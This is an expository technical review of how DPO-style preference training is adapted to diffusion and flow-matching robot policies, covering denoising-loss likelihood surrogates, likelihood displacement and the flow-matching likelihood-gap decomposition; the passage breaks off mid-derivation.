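# Likelihood surrogates in preference training of diffusion and flow-matching robot policies

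## Preference training of robot policies that denoise actions

In preference training, a person marks the better of two behaviours, and the model learns to favour it. A widely used method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed for language models. DPO needs the model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular behaviour. A language model computes this number in normal use, but many current robot policies don't. They generate motion by turning random noise into commands, and finding the probability of the finished motion takes a lot of computation. Researchers who apply DPO to these policies replace the log-likelihood with a likelihood surrogate, a quantity that is easier to compute.

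The comparisons often come from corrections. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on tasks that included plugging a small USB lamp into a power strip. The left arm holds up the strip while the right arm brings the plug to a socket with almost no clearance. In one common failure, the edge of the plug hits the rim of the socket and slips off-axis. An operator who sees this coming triggers a rollback, which rewinds the robot to just before the error began. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were, then steer the arms through a correct insertion. The system stores the failed motion and the correction as a pair, with the correction marked as preferred. For the USB task, the operators collected 30 pairs in each of three rounds, on top of 389 ordinary demonstrations.

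An older approach, DAgger, keeps only the correction and trains the robot to imitate it. Wu and colleagues also keep the failure, because imitation alone gives the policy no information about which nearby motions to avoid. The training loss requires a preferred and a rejected action from the same state, but the two recorded motions share only their starting state. For states along the failed motion, Wu and colleagues therefore construct the preferred action as a smooth curve that joins the corrected path and then follows it. This means some preferred actions in training are motions that neither the human nor the robot carried out. The connecting curve typically spans only a few millimetres to a centimetre.

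The robot-learning stack in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses the same rollback procedure and loss, so it is largely another application of the same method. Corrections can also be used without DPO. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs human interventions with robot actions in much the same way, but trains a separate preference model and uses its gradient to steer a frozen policy at run time. The missing likelihood becomes a problem when the pairs are used to update the policy's own weights through DPO.

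### How these policies generate motion

Wu and colleagues start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands generated together. Here a chunk holds 50 steps, or one second of motion. Each step has ten numbers per arm (position, rotation and gripper width), so a chunk for two arms has 1,000 dimensions.

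A diffusion policy can generate such a chunk. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced the approach and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 manipulation tasks. One advantage is that it can handle situations with several good actions. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that predicts the average hits the obstacle, whereas a diffusion policy can generate either route.

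Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, set out the mechanics. The policy begins with a chunk $a^K$ of pure Gaussian noise. A neural network looks at the noisy chunk and at the robot's observation $s$, and estimates the noise $\varepsilon_\theta(a^k, s, k)$ in it. The policy removes part of that noise, adds a little fresh randomness, and repeats:

$$a^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k(a^k, \varepsilon_\theta(a^k, s, k)),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big), \qquad k = K, \dots, 1.$$

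After up to 100 steps, the result $a^0$ is the chunk. The robot carries out all of it or only the first part, observes again, and generates the next chunk.

A flow-matching policy also turns noise into actions, using a learned velocity field. In training, a straight line connects a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $a$, with points $a_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. The velocity along that line is $a - \epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s)$ learns to predict it. To act, the policy samples new noise and follows the predicted velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Wu and colleagues use ten steps.

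Both kinds of policy usually begin with behaviour cloning, that is, training on demonstrations. The procedure takes a demonstrated chunk, mixes in a known amount of noise, and penalises the squared error of the network's prediction. For the flow-matching case the loss on one chunk is

$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\| v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s) - (a - \epsilon) \big\|^2 .$$

This is the denoising loss. It takes little compute because each training step needs only one noise level and one noise sample, and doesn't require calculating the demonstrated chunk's probability under the policy.

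### From a comparison to a loss

DPO starts from an older objective. Suppose a reward $r(s,a)$ expresses how good action $a$ is in situation $s$. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with high expected reward that stays close to a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one that behaviour cloning or its language equivalent produced:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[r(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

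The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the actions that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, in language models, the penalty keeps the model's outputs in the range where the reward estimate is reliable and stops them from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

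The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(s)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference policy with every action reweighted by its reward. If one action's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, its weight relative to the other is multiplied by $e$, so a small $\beta$ allows large changes and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its reference. However, $Z(s)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum or integral over every possible action.

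Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

They then brought in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice in which a judge prefers $a^w$ to $a^l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(s,a^w) - r(s,a^l)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the difference of rewards counts, so the unknown $Z(s)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy being trained:

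$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l\mid s)}.$$

Each of the two terms in $m$ is the implicit reward of an action, and $m$ is the margin. Gradient descent on this loss moves the weights along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)\big),$$

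which pushes towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start, when policy and reference agree, and fades as the margin grows. It never reaches zero, so some pressure to widen the margin always remains.

The reference policy constrains the trained policy less here than in the KL-regularized objective from which DPO is derived, because the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, while the DPO loss uses the reference only at the two stored actions. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, each round also takes the previous round's policy as its new reference, so the original reference continues to influence training mainly through the demonstrations that they keep mixing into the batches.

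### The missing number

DPO needs four log-likelihoods to evaluate $m$ for one pair, one for each of the two actions under each of the two policies. These are easy to compute for a language model because it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the log-likelihood of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

A diffusion policy offers nothing so direct. Each denoising step is a Gaussian with a known formula, but many different sequences of steps can end in the same chunk, and the likelihood of the chunk is the total over all of them:

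$$\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s) = \int p(a^K)\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k, s)\; da^{1}\cdots da^{K}.$$

Direct integration is infeasible with 1,000 numbers per chunk and dozens of steps. Ren and colleagues work around this in reward-based training by recording the intermediate chunks when the robot acts. They then use the product of the Gaussian step probabilities along that run, called the denoising-chain likelihood. This can't be computed for an operator's correction, because a human arm movement has no denoising history. Even if it could, the probability of one denoising run differs from the probability of the chunk it produces.

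Flow matching takes each noise sample to its action chunk along a single path, so one can in principle compute the likelihood by running the flow backwards and tracking how it expands or contracts space. Doing this for both actions of every pair at every training step would be slow. Wu and colleagues instead use the denoising loss $\ell_\theta(s,a)$ as a stand-in for the negative log-likelihood, so a fall in the loss on an action counts as a rise in its likelihood.

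### Likelihood displacement

Some failures in this setting are unrelated to the likelihood surrogate. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected actions, so both log-ratios can fall as long as the rejected action's falls further. Suppose the log-likelihood of the preferred action falls from −10 to −15 during training, and that of the rejected action falls from −12 to −25. The log-ratios are then −5 and −13, and their difference is +8. The loss has decreased, but the policy is now less likely to take the action that the operator demonstrated.

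The gradient shows when this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small step on one pair changes the margin in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. It changes the log-likelihood of the preferred action in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer, this expression is negative, so the update lowers the likelihood of both actions while the margin between them still widens. The argument covers a single step on a single pair, and real optimisers mix many pairs, but it does not depend on the model being a language model.

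Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and studied it in language models, where the likelihoods are exact. They used a single prompt and one-word answers. After they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained included other spellings of "Yes". They call the first kind of outcome catastrophic and the second benign. The two differ in where the lost probability goes, and the loss has no term for that.

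The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that the model itself had generated. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so training favored one refusal over a similar one, and probability shifted to compliant answers. They derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations, with the same form as the expression above. This score correctly ranked groups of training examples by how much displacement they caused, but simple textual overlap did not. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an imitation term on the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

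Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that the average likelihoods of both answers also fell on test data, not only on the training pairs. They measured the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ on a common preference dataset and found it positive for 71.4% of the test pairs, which is the condition under which both likelihoods can fall together, though they need not. To counter the fall, they shrink the weight on the rejected answer, which raises the likelihood of the preferred one but reduces the margin somewhat.

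Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a reason to doubt that the optimiser is to blame for failing to find the solution that the theory promises. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalises departure from the reference only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimum of that second objective gives each answer in the dataset, preferred or rejected, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. This is because the penalty, $x\log x$ in the ratio $x = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is lowest at $x = 1/e$ rather than at $x = 1$. The theorem does not prove that a particular training run ends there, but it does mean that a low loss is not enough to show that the policy is close to the reference.

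An imitation term that maintains the likelihood of preferred answers does not always prevent losses on other tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model with such a term. The preferred answers kept roughly their original likelihood, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the likelihood of the rejected ones. Accuracy dropped by 30 percentage points on one task outside the preference data but hardly changed on another. Yuan did not run a comparison without the imitation term and does not claim to know which part of the training caused the drop.

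Robot corrections seem prone to the same problem. The preferred and rejected chunks in the USB task begin from the same state and may differ by millimetres, though no one has shown that closeness in space implies the internal similarity that Razin and colleagues measured. A continuous action space offers little protection. The two stored chunks are single points with zero probability, so the requirement that probabilities sum to one places almost no limit on how far the density at both may fall. It is also harder than with text to judge where the probability goes, because a motion has no obvious opposite and the policy may drift to one that nobody demonstrated or ruled out.

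These problems with DPO would remain even if exact likelihoods could be computed for robot policies, but the surrogate makes displacement harder to confirm. With a language model, a researcher who suspects displacement can check whether the log-likelihood of the preferred answer has fallen. In Wu and colleagues' robot experiment, plain DPO drove the implicit reward of preferred actions far below zero while the margin stayed positive, which looks like displacement. But the curve they plotted consists of denoising losses, which differ from the true log-likelihood by a likelihood gap that may itself change as the weights change.

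## How a denoising loss replaces the log-likelihood

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising losses into DPO with Diffusion-DPO, a method for image generators described in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. They changed the DPO loss step by step until it contained only squared prediction errors. Some steps produce a bound, some are approximations that can err in either direction, and some are conventions. The account below mostly follows the restatement in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), with robot states and action chunks in place of prompts and images.

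### Moving the reward and the penalty to the denoising chain

The probability of a single denoising run is easy to compute, unlike that of the finished chunk, so Wallace and colleagues moved the problem from chunks to runs. Write $c = (a^0, a^1, \dots, a^K)$ for the chain of one run, from the finished chunk $a^0$ back to the pure noise $a^K$. The reward $R(s,c)$ now belongs to chains, and the reward of a chunk is the average over the chains by which the policy might have reached it:

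$$r(s,a^0) = \mathbb{E}_{c\,\sim\,p_\theta(c\mid a^0,s)}\,[R(s,c)].$$

Defining the reward on whole denoising chains is a convention and adds no error by itself. People judge only the finished motion, but any reward on action chunks fits this definition if every chain that ends in the same chunk gets the same reward.

The KL penalty moves to chains as well. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes the new penalty as an upper bound on the old one, which becomes clear when it is split into two parts:

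$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(c\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid s)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a^0\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(c\mid a^0,s)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid a^0,s)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, and it penalises a policy for reaching the same actions as the reference by different denoising routes. The chain penalty is therefore too strict, but the strictness gives little protection because the DPO loss uses the reference only on the stored pairs.

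The rest of the DPO algebra carries over, with chains in place of actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{chain}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(c^w\mid s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^w\mid s)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(c^l\mid s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^l\mid s)}\Big]\Big).$$

Here $c^w$ and $c^l$ are chains by which the current policy would reach the preferred and the rejected action. The average log-ratio of such chains is larger than the log-ratio of the action, again by a KL divergence between denoising routes. The margin subtracts one action's excess from the other's, so it can be too large or too small.

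### Making the loss computable

The average over chains sits inside the log-sigmoid, so an accurate estimate would need many chains for each pair. Since $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality lets the average move outside:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[X]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(X)\big].$$

The new loss is an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{chain}}$. Different policies can minimize the two losses, because the bound also rises when the margin varies from chain to chain.

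A chain may have 100 steps, and its log-ratio is a sum with one term per step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how a further use of Jensen's inequality reduces the sum to a single random step. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the preferred and the rejected log-ratio at step $k$, then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k\Big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta K\Delta_k)\big],$$

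with $k$ uniform between 1 and $K$. This is a bound in the same direction.

The formula still requires the chains by which the current policy would have arrived at a given action, and there is no practical way to sample them. Wallace and colleagues substitute the forward process $q$, which adds Gaussian noise to the finished action and can reach any noise level in one draw. This approximation can raise or lower the loss, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the chain loss. It works well if the policy's denoising steps accurately undo the forward noise. Behaviour cloning trains them to do that on demonstrations, but preference training then changes the policy while $q$ stays the same.

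After this substitution, the average log-ratio of the chains is the difference between two evidence lower bounds (ELBOs):

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(c\mid s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid s)}\Big] = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(s,a^0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a^0).$$

Each ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood under its own policy, but the difference between two ELBOs does not bound the difference between the log-likelihoods. If the ELBO difference grows by 2, the action may have become more likely under the trained policy, or that policy's ELBO may have moved closer to an unchanged log-likelihood. For flow matching, *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (2026) and *FlowCPO* (2026) give an exact expression for the likelihood gap.

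Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, consider the forward process a poor substitute. They run a deterministic version of the denoiser backwards from the finished image and use the resulting path as the chain. They report that training converges more than twice as fast. However, their method relies on another approximation, that the network predicts nearly the same noise at neighbouring steps.

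The remaining step is to turn the step probabilities into squared errors. Given the finished action and the noisier chunk $a^k$, the forward process has a Gaussian distribution over the slightly cleaner chunk $a^{k-1}$, and so does the policy's own step. If both have the same variance, the KL divergence between them depends only on the squared distance between their means, and it equals a weight $\omega_k$ times the squared error of the noise prediction. This calculation requires the average over $a^{k-1}$ to stay inside the log-sigmoid. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) keeps it there by substituting the forward process before applying Jensen's inequality. If all the averaging has already moved outside, the average over $a^{k-1}$ has to move back in, which lowers the loss instead of raising it.

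With $e_\theta^w = \|\varepsilon^w - \varepsilon_\theta(a^{w,k},s,k)\|^2$ for the error on the noised preferred action, and similar symbols for the other three terms, the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta K\,\omega_k\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big).$$

The preference loss falls when the trained network predicts the noise on the preferred action better than the reference network does, or predicts the noise on the rejected action worse.

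Researchers usually replace $\omega_k$ with a constant, as ordinary diffusion training already does, but the resulting loss is no longer the ELBO. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight that an ELBO requires for flow matching as $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the share of the action in the mixture and $1-t$ is the share of noise. This weight is 9 when the mixture is 90% action and 1/9 when it is 10% action, a ratio of 81 to 1. A constant weight therefore gives the noisiest mixtures far more influence than the ELBO would.

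### The flow-matching form

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, adapted the loss to flow-matching video generators and called it Flow-DPO. Velocity errors take the place of noise errors. In the notation for robots, where $t=1$ is the finished action (Liu and colleagues number time the other way), it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Flow}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\log\sigma\Big(-\tfrac{\beta_t}{2}\big[(h_\theta^w - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (h_\theta^l - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta^w = \big\|v_\theta(a^w_t,t\mid s) - (a^w-\epsilon^w)\big\|^2 .$$

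An error in the noise is $t$ times the corresponding error in the velocity, so converting the Diffusion-DPO loss gives $\beta_t = \beta t^2$. Liu and colleagues found that a constant $\beta$ worked better than this schedule. On one set of prompts, videos from the model trained with the schedule beat the original model's on text alignment 28% of the time, compared with 68% for the constant. Visual quality was similar. The model that scored these comparisons had also labelled the training pairs, so the result supports the constant only as a practical choice for video and doesn't justify using it for robots.

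In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to derive the weight for flow matching directly. A flow follows a deterministic path and has no step probabilities, so they first add random noise to the sampler. The weight they obtain depends on how much noise they add. The amount Xue and colleagues use gives the same $t/(1-t)$, but other amounts give different weights. A robot policy that samples deterministically has no such noise, so the derivation doesn't determine a unique weight for it. In practice, they use a constant weight, as others do.

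Wu and colleagues carry the flow-matching form over to robot actions. From the denoising loss $\ell_\theta(s,a)$ they define the implicit reward of an action as

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) - \ell_\theta(s,a)\big).$$

The plain preference loss is then $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(s,a^w) - r_\theta(s,a^l)\big)$. Suppose $\beta = 100$ and both actions start with a denoising loss of 0.50. If training lowers the loss on the correction to 0.46 and raises the loss on the failed motion to 0.52, the implicit rewards are 2 and −1. The margin of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of preferring the correction.

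In DPO, the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of a KL penalty, but here it has also absorbed the number of steps and the dropped weights, so it no longer has its original meaning. *Linear-DPO* reports that the combined coefficient for image models can be around 2,500, far above the values for language models. At 2,500, a difference of 0.001 in squared error changes the margin by 2.5. The paper also reports that existing methods need gradient clipping and learning rates as small as $10^{-8}$ to train stably.

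### Averaging inside and outside the log-sigmoid

The losses of Liu and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues differ mainly in where they average over time and noise. Wu and colleagues average the margin before applying the log-sigmoid, while Liu and colleagues apply the log-sigmoid to the margin at each noise level and then average the results. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of Liu and colleagues is at least as large as that of Wu and colleagues for the same policy and the same $\beta$.

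If the average over noise levels is taken inside the loss function, a large improvement at one level can offset a preference for the wrong action at another. Taking the average outside gives each level its own loss. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets this second form as assigning a separate implicit reward to each timestep. The gradient becomes small at levels where the preferred action is already far ahead and stays large at the others.

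The average inside the log-sigmoid is harder to estimate. Suppose the margin for one pair is 3 at half of the draws of time and noise and −1 at the other half. The true average is 1, which gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$. A training step that uses one draw gets a loss of either 0.05 or 1.31, which average 0.68. Averaging two draws before applying the log-sigmoid lowers the expected loss to 0.50, and more draws bring it closer to 0.31. The estimated margin is correct on average, but the estimated loss is too high on average. The gradient is also biased, because its factor $\sigma(-m)$ is larger on draws where the estimated margin $m$ is low.

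When each pair gets exactly one draw of time and noise, the expected value of the sampled loss is the loss with the average outside. A researcher can therefore write down the loss with the average inside but train on the loss with the average outside.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, analysed this bias for a language model that generates text by filling in masked words and whose likelihood must also be replaced with an ELBO. They prove that the bias in the loss is at most the standard deviation of the estimated margin, averaged over pairs, so reducing the noise in the margin also limits the bias. By default they use eight samples per ELBO, each at a different noise level, because this reduces the variance more than repeating one level. They also use the same samples for the trained model and the reference, so that errors common to both cancel in the difference. The standard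 deviation grows in proportion to $\beta$, so the large values of $\beta$ used for image models make the problem worse.

Researchers disagree about whether the preferred and rejected samples should share the same noise. According to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), the original Diffusion-DPO used the same noise for both images, but independent noise gave slightly better results.

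More samples remove only the estimation error. Even an exact average gives a difference between ELBOs, or between reweighted denoising losses, rather than between log-likelihoods. Zhu and colleagues argue that for a well-trained model the ELBO is very close to the log-likelihood, and that the symmetric form of DPO reduces the remaining error. This argument is reasonable at the start of preference training, when the model still fits its data, but weaker later, because the loss falls as the model fits rejected samples worse.

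### From images to robots

In image generation, a person compares two images for the same prompt, each produced by one denoising run. A robot policy generates many action chunks in an episode, each conditioned on a state that its earlier actions helped produce, and a single judgement may cover dozens of decisions.

One way to handle this is to compare whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ includes the physics of the environment, but the physics is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio:

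$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The surrogate replaces each term with a fall in denoising loss. GRAPE, an earlier preference method for VLAs, compares trajectories this way, but the whole sum gets one label. If a failed attempt has 20 chunks and only two caused the failure, the loss makes all 20 less likely, including the ones that brought the arm safely to the socket. Wu and colleagues argue that this weakens the training signal at each state. The sum is also noisier to estimate. With independent samples and equal variances, a sum of 20 terms has 20 times the variance of one term.

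Comparing actions state by state gives a more precise signal, but both actions have to start from the same state, or the normalising constant $Z(s)$ differs between them and doesn't cancel. Recorded motions rarely provide such pairs beyond their first state, so Wu and colleagues construct some of the preferred actions. They have no rejected action for states along the correction, so they use the same action on both sides of the comparison, which then contributes no gradient.

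Robot corrections also differ in where the preferred action comes from. A policy can generate both sides of a pair itself, as in *NeurRAFT* (2026), which ranks a motion planner's own trajectories by their clearance from obstacles. An operator's correction is an action that the policy did not produce and might almost never produce. Liu and colleagues worked with a similar kind of data, since their preference pairs came from 12 existing video generators. Such actions may not fit the forward-process approximation, which assumes that adding noise to an action gives chains like the ones the policy would have used to reach it. Behaviour cloning pushes the policy towards this match on demonstrations, but there is less reason to expect it in the states where an operator intervenes, because the policy is failing there. The reference's denoising loss on a correction is also likely to start high, which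 leaves more room for it to fall during training.

### The denoising-chain likelihood

The main alternative is the denoising-chain likelihood of a recorded run. Written out in full, it is

$$p_\theta(c\mid s) = p(a^K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}\big(a^{k-1};\ \mu_k(a^k,\varepsilon_\theta(a^k,s,k)),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big).$$

Its logarithm is a sum of squared distances between where each step landed and where the policy expected it to land, apart from terms that do not depend on the weights:

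$$\log p_\theta(c\mid s) = \mathrm{const} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\big\|a^{k-1} - \mu_k(a^k,\varepsilon_\theta(a^k,s,k))\big\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used these step probabilities in Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), a reinforcement-learning method for image generators. DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision and gives the reward after the last one. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) brought the step probabilities into DPO with D3PO, which compares the recorded denoising runs that produced two images. For robots, Ren and colleagues' Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO) places the denoising decisions inside the robot's own decision process. The policy takes $K$ denoising steps, the robot executes the resulting chunk and receives any reward, and the next $K$ steps begin from new noise.

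For reward-based training, the chain likelihood is the right quantity. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[r(s,a^0)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid s)\big],$$

and it doesn't require the likelihood of the finished chunk. In a pairwise loss the chain likelihood is still exact for the chain, but a higher ratio for one recorded route to an action does not show that the action has become more likely overall.

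The method needs a recorded chain because every term compares two successive chunks, $a^k$ and $a^{k-1}$, and the finished action does not determine them. Storing and re-evaluating the chain also takes more computation than using a single noised sample. *SIPO* (2025) lists heavy computation as a shared drawback of DDPO and D3PO. Ren and colleagues reduce the computation by training only the last few denoising steps and using a frozen copy of the policy for the earlier ones.

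It also needs a stochastic sampler. If $\sigma_k$ is zero, the policy can reach only one point from $a^k$. After any change to the weights that moves this point, the recorded step has probability zero and the formula gives no useful gradient. Most flow-matching policies sample in this deterministic way. A common solution is to add noise to each step of length $\delta$, together with a correction:

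$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{g_t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{t\,v_\theta - a_t}{1-t}\Big]\delta + g_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The size of the noise is $g_t$, and the extra term in the brackets is meant to keep the distribution at each time the same as in the deterministic flow. The two distributions match exactly only if the steps are infinitely small and flow matching has fitted the velocity field perfectly. A policy with ten steps meets neither condition, and preference training can move the velocity field further from a perfect fit. Training would then improve a noisy version of the policy, which may behave differently from the deterministic version that runs on the robot.

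Xue and colleagues prove that, apart from discretisation error, maximising the DDPO step likelihood has the same optimum as minimising a denoising loss whose target is the slightly cleaner sample instead of the fully clean one. This noisier target increases the variance, and it slowed training in their tests on two image datasets.

An operator's correction has no denoising chain. For methods that need one, researchers can have people rank the policy's own attempts, but this loses the demonstration of what the robot should have done. They could also construct a chain for the correction. The inversion of Li and colleagues would do this by running the denoiser backwards, though they tested it only on images and it takes a pass through the network for every step. Adding forward noise to the correction takes much less compute, but averaging the log-ratio over chains made this way gives the difference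 between two ELBOs, which is again the Diffusion-DPO surrogate.

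## When the denoising loss equals the likelihood

In *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, Han, Sun and Lin proved the exact expression for the likelihood gap in flow matching. *FlowCPO*, which proposes a preference method for flow models, restates their theorem. Han, Sun and Lin number time from the action to the noise. Here time runs in the same direction as earlier, from noise at $t=0$ to the finished action at $t=1$.

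### The decomposition

For a fixed situation $s$ and action $a$, the noised copies $x = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$ of the action have a Gaussian distribution $q_t$ with mean $ta$ and standard deviation $1-t$. The policy's samples, on their way from noise to action, have a distribution $p_t$ at time $t$. At $t=0$, both distributions are the standard Gaussian. At $t=1$, $q_t$ is concentrated at the single point $a$, and $p_t$ is the policy's action distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$.

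The formula uses two errors at each noised copy. The velocity error is the one that the denoising loss squares and averages. The score error is a difference between gradients of log-densities, which point in the direction where a density rises fastest:

$$\delta_v = (a-\epsilon) - v_\theta(x,t\mid s), \qquad \delta_s = \nabla\log q_t(x) - \nabla\log p_t(x).$$

For any positive weight $w(t)$ and any small cutoff $\eta$ before the end of the path, Han, Sun and Lin prove that

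$$-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = H_\eta + J_w(a) + G_w(a) + B_\eta(a).$$

The entropy term $H_\eta = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\eta^2)$ depends only on the cutoff and the number of dimensions $d$, so it is the same for every action and every policy. The weighted flow-matching loss is

$$J_w(a) = \int_0^{1-\eta} w(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_v\|^2\,dt,$$

which becomes the ordinary denoising loss $\ell_\theta(s,a)$ when $w=1$ and the cutoff goes to zero. The interior residual is

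$$G_w(a) = \int_0^{1-\eta} \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle \delta_v,\ \delta_s - w(t)\,\delta_v\big\rangle\,dt.$$

It is zero if the score error equals $w(t)$ times the velocity error at every point. The boundary residual $B_\eta$ comes from stopping early. It is the difference between the negative log-likelihood of $a$ and the average negative log-likelihood, under $p_{1-\eta}$, of slightly noisy copies of $a$. It goes to zero as $\eta$ does.

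The proof follows the KL divergence from $q_t$ to $p_t$ along the path. Both distributions obey a continuity equation, which expresses that moving samples around neither creates nor destroys probability. Differentiating the divergence and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t) = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\langle \delta_v, \delta_s\rangle .$$

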